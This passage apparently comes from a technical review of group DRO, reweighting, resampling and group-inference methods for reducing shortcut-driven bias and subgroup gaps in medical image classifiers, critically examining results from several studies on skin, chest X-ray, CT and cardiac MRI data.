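| Average | 0.810 | 0.803 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
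| Worst of the 18 groups | 0.617 | 0.673 | 0.640 | 0.647 |

The size-adjusted version did best for malignant lesions on dark skin, raising the AUC by 0.067, but the AUC for non-neoplastic conditions on dark skin fell by the same amount. A clinic might accept that exchange, since a missed cancer usually does more harm than a misclassified rash. The group DRO objective does not account for this difference in harm, because it treats a loss of 0.5 as equally bad in every group.

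The group with the lowest AUC also changed. Under ERM, it was benign growths on type 6 skin, at 0.617. Size-adjusted group DRO raised that AUC to 0.710 but lowered the AUC for benign growths on type 2 skin from 0.723 to 0.647, the new minimum.

Measuring the gap between groups can make such results look better than they are. For non-neoplastic conditions, the AUC gap between the best and worst skin types narrowed from 0.083 to 0.030, but mainly because the best results got worse. The AUC rose by only 0.010 for type 1 skin and fell by 0.077 for type 5. The improvement for malignant lesions was more genuine. The AUC for type 6 rose from 0.747 to 0.867, and no type's AUC fell by more than 0.030. The average gap across the three diagnoses fell from 0.149 to 0.082, which combines both kinds of change.

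Fixed equal weights avoided such a large trade-off. They achieved about two thirds of the gain for malignant lesions on dark skin and left the AUC for non-neoplastic conditions there almost unchanged. They had done far worse than group DRO on the bandage data, so weights that respond to the losses were worth having there but not on the Fitzpatrick data. Plain group DRO was also erratic on the Fitzpatrick data, where its AUC for malignant lesions on type 6 skin averaged 0.810 with a standard deviation of 0.104.

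### The artefact stays in the representation

The Rochester team also examined the networks' internal representations. They grouped similar representations into clusters and measured purity, which is high when each cluster consists mostly of images from one group. If a network discarded information about bandages, benign lesions with and without bandages would end up in the same clusters, and purity would fall. On the bandage data, average purity was 0.815 for ERM, 0.798 for group DRO and 0.811 for the size-adjusted version. Group DRO improved the predictions with almost no change in how separable the groups were, which agrees with the earlier evidence that it mostly reweights features the network has already learned.

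In adversarial training, a second classifier tries to detect the artefact from the network's internal representation, and the network is trained to make that classifier fail. On its own, the method left purity at 0.816 and reached an accuracy of 0.730 in the rare group. It failed to hide the bandages in benign images. The team suspected that the representation retained this information because the disease classifier was still using it.

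They combined the two approaches by training the disease classifier with group DRO and the representation against the adversary. They then retrained only the final classifier on a small balanced set of validation images, as in deep feature reweighting. Purity fell to 0.723. Purity has no obvious ideal value, because the groups also differ in diagnosis and a good representation should keep diagnoses separate. But average accuracy remained high at 0.863, so the fall in purity probably reflects lost information about bandages rather than the disease.

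On the bandage data, the combination was only slightly more accurate than size-adjusted group DRO, with 0.813 against 0.803 in the rare group and 0.800 against 0.786 in the worst group. It looked more useful on the Fitzpatrick data. Its average AUC was 0.810, the same as ERM's, and it raised the AUC for malignant lesions on dark skin to 0.837. It was also the only method with a clear gain for non-neoplastic conditions on light skin, from 0.777 to 0.803, but the AUC for the same conditions on dark skin still fell from 0.855 to 0.830.

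It is hard to tell which part of the combined method produced these gains, because it learned from the balanced validation images, while group DRO used them only to choose among models. Retraining the final layer of an ERM network on such images alone raised accuracy in the rare group to 0.865, although accuracy in another group fell to 0.758. The study reports no results for the combined method without this retraining.

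Work outside imaging offers some evidence that the two approaches complement each other. *A robust adversarial learning framework for EEG emotion recognition*, which classifies emotions from recordings of brain activity, added a different form of robust optimisation after adversarial training. Accuracy rose by a further 4.3 and 2.8 percentage points on its two data sets, while robust optimisation alone helped less.

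### Weight collapse in very small groups

Group DRO updates the group weights gradually, but a group whose loss stays high still ends up with almost all the weight. If one of eight groups has a loss stuck at 0.8 while the others are at 0.3, a step size of 0.01 gives that group more than 95% of the weight after 1,000 updates. If the group contains only a handful of patients, the network is then learning almost entirely from them.

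*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, the 2026 study mentioned earlier, counters this by penalising unequal group weights. One of its tasks is to classify chest CT scans as healthy, COVID-19 or one of two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. The four diagnoses and two sexes make eight groups. Of the 734 training scans, 125 came from women with adenocarcinoma and only five from women with squamous cell carcinoma.

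The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the actual weights w and equal ones. For eight groups it is

D(w) = w₁ ln(8w₁) + w₂ ln(8w₂) + … + w₈ ln(8w₈)

D(w) is 0 when all the weights are equal and ln 8 = 2.08 when one group has all the weight. If the weights maximise the weighted loss minus α × D(w), each group's weight is proportional to exp(loss/α). In the example above, α = 0.5 would limit the hard group to 28% of the weight instead of letting it approach 100%. A very large α would make all the groups count equally. ERM weights groups by their size, so this case matches ERM only when all groups are equally large, although the paper treats the two as equivalent.

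The paper's formulas do not have this effect. They add the penalty to the loss that trains the network, but the penalty depends only on the group weights, so it does not change the network's gradient. The formula that updates the group weights does not contain α. Following the formulas literally therefore gives the same training procedure for every value of α. The code may differ from the formulas, but the results do not show an orderly effect of α.

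The study reports F1 scores on 155 validation scans. The F1 score is 2t/(2t + e), where t is the number of patients correctly given a diagnosis and e is the number who were wrongly given it or who have it but were missed. The baselines are weighted cross-entropy, which is the logarithmic loss with extra weight for some classes, and focal loss, which gives less weight to scans that the network already classifies confidently. The study does not include a comparison with plain ERM.

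| Training method | Women, squamous | Women, average | Men, average | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted cross-entropy | 0.250 | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.765 |
| Focal loss | 0.462 | 0.758 | 0.795 | 0.777 |
| Plain group DRO (α = 0) | 0.526 | 0.805 | 0.804 | 0.804 |
| α = 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.735 | 0.783 | 0.759 |
| α = 0.3 | 0.375 | 0.752 | 0.822 | 0.787 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.636 | 0.822 | 0.809 | 0.815 |
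| α = 1.0 | 0.316 | 0.721 | 0.852 | 0.787 |

The paper recommends α = 0.5, which beat plain group DRO by 0.011 overall and by 0.110 for women with squamous cell carcinoma. But the other three values of α all did worse than plain group DRO on both measures, and the scores rise and fall without a pattern as α changes. The smallest counts that would give that group's scores are five correct diagnoses and nine errors for plain group DRO, and seven correct and eight errors for α = 0.5, so two more correctly diagnosed scans could account for the difference. The researchers also chose α using the same scans on which they report results, so a separate test set might not show any advantage.

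The method also puts the smallest groups at a disadvantage when a batch contains none of their scans. The algorithm sets a missing group's loss to zero for that update, so the group's weight falls relative to the others. About 95% of random batches of eight scans would contain none of the five women with squamous cell carcinoma, while 78% would include at least one woman with adenocarcinoma. The rare group would therefore need a loss about 15 times as high as the adenocarcinoma group's to gain weight at the same rate. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues avoids this problem by choosing each group with equal probability.

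The paper's other task was to detect COVID-19 in scans from four centres, with each centre as a group. The average F1 was 0.835 with α = 0.5, compared with 0.817 for plain group DRO and 0.827 for focal loss, but only 0.726 with α = 0.3. At one centre, all the paper's own models scored below 0.5. The paper's data table lists no COVID-19 scans from that centre in the validation set, so the F1 for COVID-19 there could not be above zero. The low scores therefore don't show how group DRO performs at a difficult hospital, although the paper attributes them to a difference in scanners or protocols that reweighting cannot overcome.

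*DuetMoE* (2026), another method for medical images, lets the weights of individual patients vary within each group and uses the same divergence to limit how far they can move from equality. The limit has to be tight in a very small group, because with five patients a divergence of ln 5 = 1.61 is enough to put all the weight on one of them.

Simple oversampling may be better for such groups, according to a larger study of heart MRI. In *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation*, Lee, Puyol-Anton and colleagues (2025) trained networks to outline parts of the heart in scans from 4,221 White and 15 Black UK Biobank participants. They tested the networks on 469 White and 223 Black participants and measured the overlap with outlines drawn by experts, where 1 is a perfect match.

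| Median overlap | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.896 | 0.846 |
| Fixed reweighting | 0.891 | 0.831 |
| Group DRO | 0.893 | 0.865 |
| Oversampling | 0.894 | 0.891 |
| Oversampling with group DRO | 0.889 | 0.881 |

Group DRO closed less than half of the gap, while oversampling almost eliminated it. Oversampling improved performance on new Black participants, even though repeatedly showing the network the same 15 people could have led it to memorise them. The comparison is not entirely fair to group DRO, because Lee and colleagues had to train it with a different loss. Their usual loss includes a measure of overlap calculated over a whole batch, which cannot be split into the separate losses for each image that group DRO needs.

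The same team had earlier traced much of the gap to image differences outside the heart. They therefore used one network to locate the heart, cropped the scan around it and trained a second network on the cropped images. Without reweighting, this raised the median overlap to 0.937 for Black participants and 0.959 for White participants. On 84 patients from a London hospital, oversampling alone did not help, but cropping improved the results for both Black and White patients.

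## What happens when the groups are wrong, unknown or empty

Group DRO and balanced resampling both need someone to divide the training images into groups. In most of the examples so far, the groups combined the diagnosis with the artefact that misled the classifier. But hospitals record a patient's sex and age far more often than the presence of a chest drain, and developers tend to use the attributes they have.

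### A sex gap that came from chest drains

Several chest X-ray classifiers have performed better for one sex than the other, and training on equal numbers of men and women did not remove the gap. One team's results did not support its suspicion that breast shadows caused the gap. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, looked for another cause. They trained pneumothorax classifiers on equal numbers of men and women, clustered the images by the networks' internal representations, and compared the clusters where predictions were best and worst. These clusters differed in how many patients had a chest drain. The classifiers also gave higher probabilities of pneumothorax to images with a drain, in both sexes and whether or not the patient had the disease.

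In a labelled sample of CheXpert images, about half of the patients with a pneumothorax had a drain (50.5% of men and 50.2% of women). Among patients without a pneumothorax, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A rule that used only the drain would therefore have an AUC of 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. Adding or removing men at random doesn't change these rates, so it doesn't change the gap in AUC.

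Olesen and colleagues then changed the mix of test patients so that men and women had equal drain rates. The AUC gap between the sexes, which was significant at the natural rates (p < 0.001), was no longer significant (p > 0.1). This is good evidence that drains explain much of the gap, but it doesn't prove that the gap vanished, because only 972 CheXpert images had drain labels. Patients in the best and worst clusters also differed in their other diseases.

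For atelectasis, the suspected shortcut was ECG wires. Among patients with the disease, the wires appeared in 99% of the images sampled from the best cluster and 50% of those from the worst. Among patients without it, the figures were 10% and 95%. The classifier evidently did better when the wires were present in patients with the disease and absent in those without it. But Olesen and colleagues do not report how often the wires appear in men and in women, so the wires' role in the sex gap for atelectasis remains a hypothesis.

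### Grouping by sex or by pacemaker

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, tested this case in a controlled experiment. In their set of 3,225 CheXpert images, effusion and pacemakers were paired in the usual way in 95% of the images of one sex and 80% of the images of the other. Half the patients of each sex had an effusion. In the test set, all eight combinations of diagnosis, pacemaker and sex were equally common, so the pacemaker gave no information about the diagnosis.

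ERM's accuracy was 0.898 on validation images with the same bias as the training images, but 0.659 on the unbiased test set. On the validation images, accuracy differed more between the sexes (0.116) than between patients with and without a pacemaker (0.058), because a classifier that relies on the pacemaker is right more often for the sex with the stronger correlation. On the unbiased test set, the sex gap was 0.052 and the pacemaker gap was 0.220. A developer who had only the validation images would probably have rebalanced by sex, which was the wrong attribute.

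Alloula and colleagues tried different groupings with group DRO, balanced resampling and two methods that change the network. They used CheXpert and three non-medical data sets with the same structure: handwritten digits, celebrity photographs and online comments. The second attribute was sex in CheXpert, colour in the digits, smiling in the photographs and mention of religion in the comments. Grouping by this attribute gave a lower AUC than ERM in 10 of the 16 combinations of method and data set. The paper reports no effect in four others and does not account for the remaining two.

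Grouping by artefact and diagnosis generally helped group DRO and resampling. The two methods that change the network need both sick and healthy patients in each group, so grouping by the artefact alone worked better for them. One of them, which trains a separate final classifier for each group, gained 0.07 in AUC on CheXpert this way.

The paper also claims that the best way to reduce a gap between the sexes may be to group by something other than sex. Its main fairness table seems to confirm this. With groups based on artefact and diagnosis, the accuracy gap across the second attribute falls from 0.064 to 0.032. But these are averages over all four data sets, and the digits account for the whole reduction. The separate results for CheXpert are less favourable:

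| Groups used in training | Worse-off sex, group DRO | Sex gap, group DRO | Worse-off sex, resampling | Sex gap, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.633 | 0.052 | 0.633 | 0.052 |
| Pacemaker × diagnosis | 0.698 | 0.051 | 0.655 | 0.065 |
| Pacemaker × diagnosis × sex | 0.688 | 0.033 | 0.673 | 0.050 |

Grouping by pacemaker and diagnosis made the classifier more accurate for the worse-off sex but did not narrow the gap between the sexes. When the groups used sex, with or without the diagnosis, accuracy for the worse-off sex stayed between 0.61 and 0.65, about the same as with ERM. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the gaps varied by up to 0.04 between runs, so even the gap's fall to 0.033 may be chance.

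### How far the weights can undo the bias

A group weight applies equally to every image in the group, so it can increase the group's influence on training but cannot change the mix of patients inside it. In the CheXpert experiment, 95% of one sex and 80% of the other fit the usual pairing of pacemaker and effusion. Whatever weights the two sexes receive, between 80% and 95% of the weighted data still fits that pairing. Weighting the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis instead can reduce that share to 50%.

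Alloula and colleagues measure how close each grouping can get to the unbiased distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the penalty on unequal group weights. With eight combinations and a target share of 1/8 for each, it is

D = (1/8) × [ln(1/(8p₁)) + ln(1/(8p₂)) + … + ln(1/(8p₈))]

where p₁ to p₈ are the shares of the combinations after weighting. D is 0 if the weighted data match the target exactly. (The paper's formula has the two distributions the other way round, but its numbers match this version.) The next table gives the shares before and after all four pacemaker × diagnosis groups receive equal weight. Each row stands for two combinations, one sick and one healthy, with the same share.

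| Combination | Training data | After weighting | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sex, usual pairing | 23.75% | 13.57% | 12.5% |
| First sex, unusual pairing | 1.25% | 5.00% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, usual pairing | 20.00% | 11.43% | 12.5% |
| Second sex, unusual pairing | 5.00% | 20.00% | 12.5% |
| D | 0.527 | 0.113 | 0 |

For the weighted data, the logarithms of target share over actual share are −0.082, 0.916, 0.090 and −0.470, and their average is 0.113. Grouping by sex leaves D at 0.527, the same as with no weighting, because the two sexes are already equally common. Grouping by all three variables reduces D to 0.

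The remaining 0.113 comes from the uneven mix of sexes within the groups. After weighting, 73% of the images of the first sex still fit the usual pairing, compared with 36% for the second, so a network that can recognise the patient's sex could still use the pacemaker. Alloula and colleagues attribute the remainder to a new correlation between sex and diagnosis, but the two stay independent in the proportions they used.

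Across the four data sets, groupings with a lower D gave a higher AUC, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.97 in absolute value. But nearly all the groupings have a D close to either 0.527 or 0.113, so the correlations mostly reflect the difference between two clusters. The theory explains why grouping by sex cannot help, but not why it hurts, because grouping by sex and ERM have the same D of 0.527.

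Completely random groups usually reduce performance as well, which suggests that the methods themselves do harm when the groups are uninformative. The training settings may have contributed. Alloula and colleagues tuned these settings, including a weak L2 penalty of 0.0001, for ERM and then used them for every method, although group DRO often depends on strong regularisation or early stopping. Training on CheXpert did use early stopping.

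Errors in the group labels did less damage than a bad choice of attribute. Group DRO and resampling got worse once more than 10% of the labels for artefact and diagnosis were wrong, but they still beat ERM when 50% were wrong. This is plausible because, if half the labels are random but follow the training proportions, about 53% of the images labelled "sick, no pacemaker" really belong to that group, compared with 6% of all images. Resampling by these noisy labels still lowers D from 0.527 to 0.189. Randomly splitting each group in two made little difference, so a developer unsure how finely to divide an attribute probably loses little by choosing the finer division.

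In this experiment, the researchers knew which artefact caused the bias, set its strength and had a label for it on every image. A hospital rarely has any of these advantages. The CheXpert set was also small, and its rarest combinations could only have had about 40 images each. Even so, a gap between two groups of patients seems to be a good reason to look for its cause, but not enough on its own to justify training on those groups.

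Developers may also overlook a group entirely. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that group DRO offers no general protection in that case. For any division of patients into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ERM already solves the group DRO problem on the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem has a higher loss than ERM on the omitted group.

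The earlier two-cue example illustrates the second outcome. Suppose group DRO covers every group except sick patients without a device. A classifier can then use the sign of disease for patients with a device and call everyone else healthy. Its highest loss in the three known groups is 0.42, as low as any classifier can achieve, but it misses every patient in the omitted group. The sign-only classifier can detect these patients and also reaches 0.42, so the two classifiers are tied under the group DRO objective. The theorem does not imply that every omitted group is harmed, or that training will find the harmful solution.

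### Inferring groups from a classifier's errors

If nobody has labelled the artefact, a biased classifier's mistakes may reveal the images that contradict it. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM for a few epochs.
2. List the training images that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network, giving the listed images more weight.

In the running example, a first network that relied only on the device would misclassify exactly the 100 images in the two small groups. If each of those images then counted nine times, all four groups would have equal weight, as if someone had labelled the devices. Training of the first network has to stop early, because a network that has memorised its training images makes no mistakes to list.

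The method depends on the first network being badly biased. If that network instead uses the sign of disease, which is right in 85% of images, it makes 150 mistakes. Only 15 of these, or 10%, fall in the small groups, the same as those groups' share of the data. Giving the misclassified images extra weight would even do harm. With a weight of nine, the sign would match the diagnosis in only 39% of the weighted data, while the device would still match it in 90%, so the second network would learn to rely on the device.

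In the Rochester skin-lesion study, Kumar and colleagues found that JTT left accuracy in the rare group almost unchanged. That group made up 0.66% of the training data and at most 2.75% of the misclassified images that JTT upweighted, so more than 97% of the extra weight went to other images.

The errors are also less informative if the network learns the artefact slowly. Joshi and colleagues compared JTT with balanced resampling that used the true group labels, on four-class, non-medical images. With a quickly learned artefact, worst-group accuracy was 63.5% for JTT and 64.4% for resampling. With a slowly learned one, JTT fell to 55.8% while resampling reached 69.9%. EIIL, which also infers groups, did not show this weakness, reaching 65.9% with the slow artefact and 64.4% with the fast one.

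JTT does not remove the need for group labels either. A developer has to choose how long to train the first network and how much weight to give its mistakes, usually by comparing worst-group accuracy on validation images with known groups. On Alloula and colleagues' CheXpert data, ERM had an AUC of 0.740. JTT reached 0.734 when they chose these settings by overall validation accuracy, and 0.791 when they used groups based on pacemaker and diagnosis.

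The other results are harder to explain. Choosing by sex also gave 0.791, but choosing by all three variables gave only 0.682, even though that grouping had the lowest divergence. This is probably due to noise, because the rarest of the eight combinations each made up 1.25% of the validation images, so a few errors could decide which settings looked best.

Gourabathina and colleagues use errors more cautiously. Their method, MARLA, gives more weight to held-out images for which the ERM network assigned the correct label a low probability. It then finds the few directions in the network's representation along which these images vary most, and adjusts the final layer only in those directions. Without group labels, MARLA had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven data sets. On two sets of clinical records, it beat ERM by 0.9 and 6.1 percentage points. MARLA still assumes that low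 confidence in the correct label identifies the patients who need help, and the skin-lesion results give reason to doubt that.

### Predicting attributes that nobody recorded

CAPRA, the method that *Beyond Metadata* proposes, tries to reconstruct missing attributes from the images. Separate networks first predict attributes such as the patient's age bracket or image quality. CAPRA then corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with recorded attributes. It keeps these probabilities instead of assigning each image to one group, and gives uncertain predictions less influence.

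The method also weights each attribute in proportion to how reliably the networks predict it, multiplied by how much the classifier's performance varies across its values. If age had a reliability of 0.6 and a performance gap of 0.3, and image quality had 0.9 and 0.1, the products would be 0.18 and 0.09. Age would then receive two thirds of the weight, although the networks predict it less reliably. On BRSET, a Brazilian collection of retinal photographs, the networks predicted quality most reliably, but age received the most weight.

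CAPRA can retrain the last layers of a classifier itself or pass its groups to another method. The comparison with group DRO used a version that infers its own groups without attribute labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each diagnosis. All figures are percentages.

| Data and task | Balanced accuracy, group DRO | With CAPRA | Worst group, group DRO | With CAPRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
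| BRSET, diabetic eye disease | 62.6 | 83.1 | 51.5 | 69.9 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 33.8 | 72.9 | 20.5 | 33.2 |
| CheXpert, effusion | 65.6 | 82.5 | 48.1 | 61.4 |

These gains are large, but the baseline was weak. Group DRO with inferred groups had the lowest worst-group accuracy of the five methods that the study combined with CAPRA on all three data sets. Across the five methods, CAPRA improved worst-group accuracy in 14 of 15 comparisons and balanced accuracy in 11. Most of the exceptions were on CheXpert, where adding CAPRA to the strongest method, deep feature reweighting, lowered worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5% and balanced accuracy from 89.5% to 81.0%. CAPRA's small set of recorded attributes may also explain part of its advantage over methods that had none.

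The method needs encouragingly few labels. On BRSET, most of the improvement came as the share of images with recorded attributes rose from 2% to 5%. However, the worst-group figures leave out groups below a minimum size, so they don't measure how well the method works for the rarest patients.

The choice of attributes is a more serious limit for artefacts. On CheXpert, CAPRA used the patient's sex and age and the view of the X-ray, but not the presence of pacemakers or drains. The experiments by Alloula and colleagues suggest that grouping by sex will not remove a shortcut based on a device. CAPRA could include devices if someone labelled them in a small set of images, but that person would first have to suspect that the devices were a shortcut.

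### When a group has no images

Better labels cannot help if the group is empty. In the running example, the training data contain 50 sick and 450 healthy patients without a device. If each sick image has weight w₁ and each healthy one weight w₂, the weighted share of sick patients among those without a device is

50w₁ / (50w₁ + 450w₂)

When w₁ is nine times as large as w₂, the share is 50%, and the absence of a device no longer suggests that the patient is healthy. If the 50 sick patients are deleted, the share becomes 0 / (0 + 450w₂), which is 0 for every value of w₁. Every patient without a device in the weighted data is then healthy, even if their X-ray shows the sign of disease. A classifier that labels all of them healthy makes no mistakes on these images, so no choice of weights can penalise it.

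The argument applies to fixed weights, group DRO and JTT because all three minimise a weighted loss over existing images. Resampling has nothing to draw from an empty group, and the first network in JTT has no images from that group to misclassify. Group DRO's size adjustment, C/√n, grows without limit as a group shrinks, but an empty group still supplies no gradient. Consistent with this, the divergence D is infinite under every weighting if one combination has a share of 0.

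A network might still correctly diagnose some sick patients who have no device. The data still contain healthy patients with a device, so the network has to use the fluid to tell sick from healthy among patients with a device, and it may apply what it learned to patients without one. Whether it does depends on its design and earlier training, and the weighted loss does not reward it for doing so. If the data contain no healthy patients with a device either, the network can fit the training data without using the fluid at all.

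Real collections have such gaps, although a missing label can look like a missing group. The drain labels that Olesen and colleagues used for the NIH collection cover 3,543 patients with a pneumothorax and none without one, so they provide no known examples of "healthy, drain" for training. Such patients do exist, as the rates of 23.0% and 14.7% in CheXpert show, and labelling more of the NIH images might well reveal some.

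In skin image datasets, a group can have few or no images. None of the malignant lesions in the ISIC data that Nauta and colleagues used had a coloured patch. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, uses a different selection of ISIC images. Its training set has patches in 111 benign images and two malignant ones, and its validation and test sets have no malignant images with a patch. A developer could give the two malignant training images any weight, but could not use the other sets to check whether this improved results on malignant lesions with patches. The benchmark excludes patches from its evaluation for lack of data. Filling such a group requires new images, either from more patients or from a generative model that adds a patch to a malignant lesion.

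## What comparisons of ERM and group DRO on medical images find

In comparisons from 2026, group DRO clearly beat ERM on medical images when each group combined a diagnosis with a strong artefact. Its results were mixed when patients were grouped by sex, age, race or tumour stage. Two large benchmarks from 2022 also used demographic groups, and neither found that methods like group DRO reliably outperformed simpler training.

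### Strong artefacts in tissue images

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five ways of correcting a network that had already learned a shortcut through ERM. Of its five data sets, one consists of synthetic squares, two were made from celebrity photographs, and two contain medical microscope images. The first medical set, Camelyon17, shows tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, from two hospitals whose images differ in colour. The second, Follicles, shows ovarian follicles, the sacs in which eggs mature. Follicles are correctly classified as primordial or growing by their number of cell layers, but growing ones are usually larger, so a network can use size as a shortcut.

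The study deliberately used very little data, with two Camelyon17 training sets of 800 images each. In one, colour matched the diagnosis 98% of the time, which left eight images in each of two small groups. In the other, the healthy images were split evenly between two hospitals, and only one group was small, again with eight images. The Follicles training set kept its natural proportions, with 93 images in the smallest group.

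Group DRO and last-layer retraining were compared with three methods based on explanations of the network's behaviour. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, first estimate the direction in the network's internal representation that corresponds to the artefact. P-ClArC then removes the component along that direction from every image's representation, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), adds edited images to the training data.

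The first three columns of the table show worst-group accuracy on new images, in per cent. The last column shows accuracy averaged over the four groups and then over the three training sets.

| Method | Camelyon17, two small groups | Camelyon17, one small group | Follicles | Average of the groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.2 | 42.1 | 48.1 | 67.7 |
| Last-layer retraining | 23.0 | 60.5 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
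| Group DRO | 53.9 | 75.6 | 66.7 | 77.6 |
| P-ClArC | 62.6 | 65.3 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7 | 54.9 | 66.7 | 78.7 |
| CFKD | 45.9 | 36.2 | 66.7 | 79.3 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 19 to 45 points. Across all nine training sets, medical and non-medical, its average group accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 64.7% for ERM, 68.8% for last-layer retraining and 75.2% to 84.1% for the explanation-based methods. CFKD therefore ranks first in the study, but most of its lead comes from the square and celebrity datasets. On the medical images, CFKD's average group accuracy is less than two points higher than group DRO's, and group DRO has the highest mean worst-group accuracy (65.4%, against 49.6% for CFKD).

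Several of the study's design choices affect the ranking. The researchers applied group DRO to an already trained network, which had often memorised its training images, so little loss remained to adjust the group weights. Last-layer retraining had to reuse the training images, although it is meant to use held-out ones. CFKD needs an expert to judge its edited images, but the study used a classifier trained on balanced data instead, which gave CFKD an advantage the other methods did not have. Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, also helped develop CFKD.

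Group DRO's gains also depended on correct group labels. When the researchers inferred the labels from clusters of heat maps, its worst-group accuracy on the second Camelyon17 set fell from 75.6% to 38.6%, below that of the uncorrected network.

### Groups defined by patient characteristics

The picture is less favourable in Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, who examined rare findings on chest X-rays. They used two collections, VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR, and measured the miss rate, the share of patients with a finding whom the classifier failed to flag. All their classifiers used the same network design, so they could separate the effects of several changes to training:

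- ERM, with the usual logarithmic loss for each finding.
- Class weighting, which gives rare findings more weight and uses a loss designed for data in which most labels are negative.
- Group DRO.
- Class-and-group weighting, which gives more weight to rare combinations of finding and patient group.
- The same class-and-group classifier with lower thresholds for flagging rare findings.

| Miss rate for rare findings (%) | VinDr, all | VinDr, worst sex | VinDr, worst age group | MIMIC, all | MIMIC, worst sex | MIMIC, worst race |
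|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.5 | 70.5 | 82.2 | 85.9 | 90.8 | 96.0 |
| Class weighting | 61.4 | 61.3 | 75.6 | 85.1 | 91.2 | 96.4 |
| Group DRO | 54.0 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 88.8 | 94.5 | 98.4 |
| Class-and-group weighting | 47.1 | 50.7 | 63.3 | 86.6 | 91.2 | 94.5 |
| Same, lower thresholds | 26.9 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 74.1 | 79.5 | 88.0 |

Group DRO missed fewer patients than ERM on VinDr-CXR and more on MIMIC-CXR, in every group shown. The MIMIC result probably deserves more weight because its test set contains 2,889 instances of rare findings, while the VinDr set has 56. On VinDr-CXR, the 95% intervals for ERM (51% to 82%) and group DRO (37% to 71%) overlap widely. All the MIMIC classifiers missed most patients with rare findings.

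*DuetMoE* proposes an alternative to group DRO and uses group DRO as a baseline in two segmentation tests. In both, the score is the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's (the Dice coefficient). In the first, the networks outlined the area to irradiate on CT scans of men with prostate cancer, and the groups were tumour stages.

| Tumour stage | Test patients | Plain network | Group DRO |
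|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 11 | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| T2 | 129 | 0.570 | 0.546 |
| T3 | 114 | 0.659 | 0.671 |
| T4 | 21 | 0.656 | 0.694 |
| All | 275 | 0.610 | 0.607 |

Here group DRO lowered the score for the two lowest-scoring stages and raised it for the two highest-scoring ones, the opposite of its purpose. With only 11 patients, the drop in T1 could easily be due to chance. A team that proposes a competing method also has little incentive to find the best settings for group DRO.

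Group DRO did better in the second test, which used photographs of the back of the eye, with race as the group. The lowest group score for outlining the optic cup was 0.850 with group DRO, 0.852 with the team's own method and 0.827 with the plain network, but the plain network's score comes from an earlier publication. A network that the team trained itself, with several specialised components but no group DRO, reached 0.842, so the gain from group DRO may be smaller than the difference from the published baseline.

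Earlier benchmarks covered more methods and data sets. Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, compared ERM with ten alternatives, including group DRO and balanced resampling, on ten data sets of X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and eye images. They grouped patients by sex, age, race or skin type and trained more than 7,000 models. For each combination of data set and attribute, they ranked the 11 methods by AUC in the worst-off group, by the AUC gap between groups and by overall AUC.

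No method was significantly better than ERM on any of the three measures, although SWAD, which averages network weights from many points in training and doesn't use group labels, ranked first for worst-group and overall AUC. By the statistical test's standard formula, with 11 methods and 20 combinations of data set and attribute, two methods' average ranks must differ by about 3.4 places for the difference to be significant. The test could therefore have missed a modest advantage for group DRO.

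*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2022) tested nine methods and similarly found that those designed to improve the worst group did no better than simple data balancing.

These benchmarks mostly test a different task from the studies on tissue images, so they do not contradict those results. Zong and colleagues list a spurious correlation as a likely source of bias in only three of their ten data sets. They more often list label errors or an unequal number of patients per group. Weighting groups by their loss is not designed to correct wrong labels. Experiments by Alloula and colleagues showed that when a device does mislead the classifier, grouping by sex leaves the link between device and diagnosis largely intact.

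Group DRO can improve most on ERM when the artefact correlates so strongly with the label that ERM relies on it almost entirely, as happened on the first Camelyon17 set and on the McGill X-rays with added dots. Group DRO had much less to correct with the real devices in the McGill data.

### Gains that disappear at another hospital

A method can also work at the hospital that supplied the training data but fail elsewhere. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024) examined this for demographic shortcuts, in which a classifier uses signs of a patient's age, sex or race to predict disease. It covered radiology, dermatology and eye images, including six chest X-ray collections from around the world.

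Correcting the shortcut reduced the performance gaps between groups on the original data, with little loss of overall performance. The classifiers that were fairest on that data were often not the fairest at external sites. Classifiers whose internal representations contained less demographic information tended to be fairer at those sites.

One plausible reason is that the gap between groups depends on the local mix of patients, diseases and scanners as well as on the classifier. A method can close the gap at the training hospital by balancing one error against another, but that balance fails when the mix changes. Removing demographic information from the representation leaves less for the classifier to use as a shortcut at any hospital, although it may also remove information that is useful for diagnosis.

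Zong and colleagues got similar results when they trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on another, using two chest X-ray collections and brain MRI scans made at two magnetic field strengths. Some methods that had ranked above ERM on the original data ranked below it on the new data, and none was significantly better than ERM. A hospital that buys a classifier therefore can't rely on the developer's fairness figures, even if they are accurate for the developer's own patients.

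### Choosing among trained models

Developers try different settings and save the network at several points during training, so they have many candidate models to choose from. The rule for choosing among them can affect performance on the worst group as much as the training method does.

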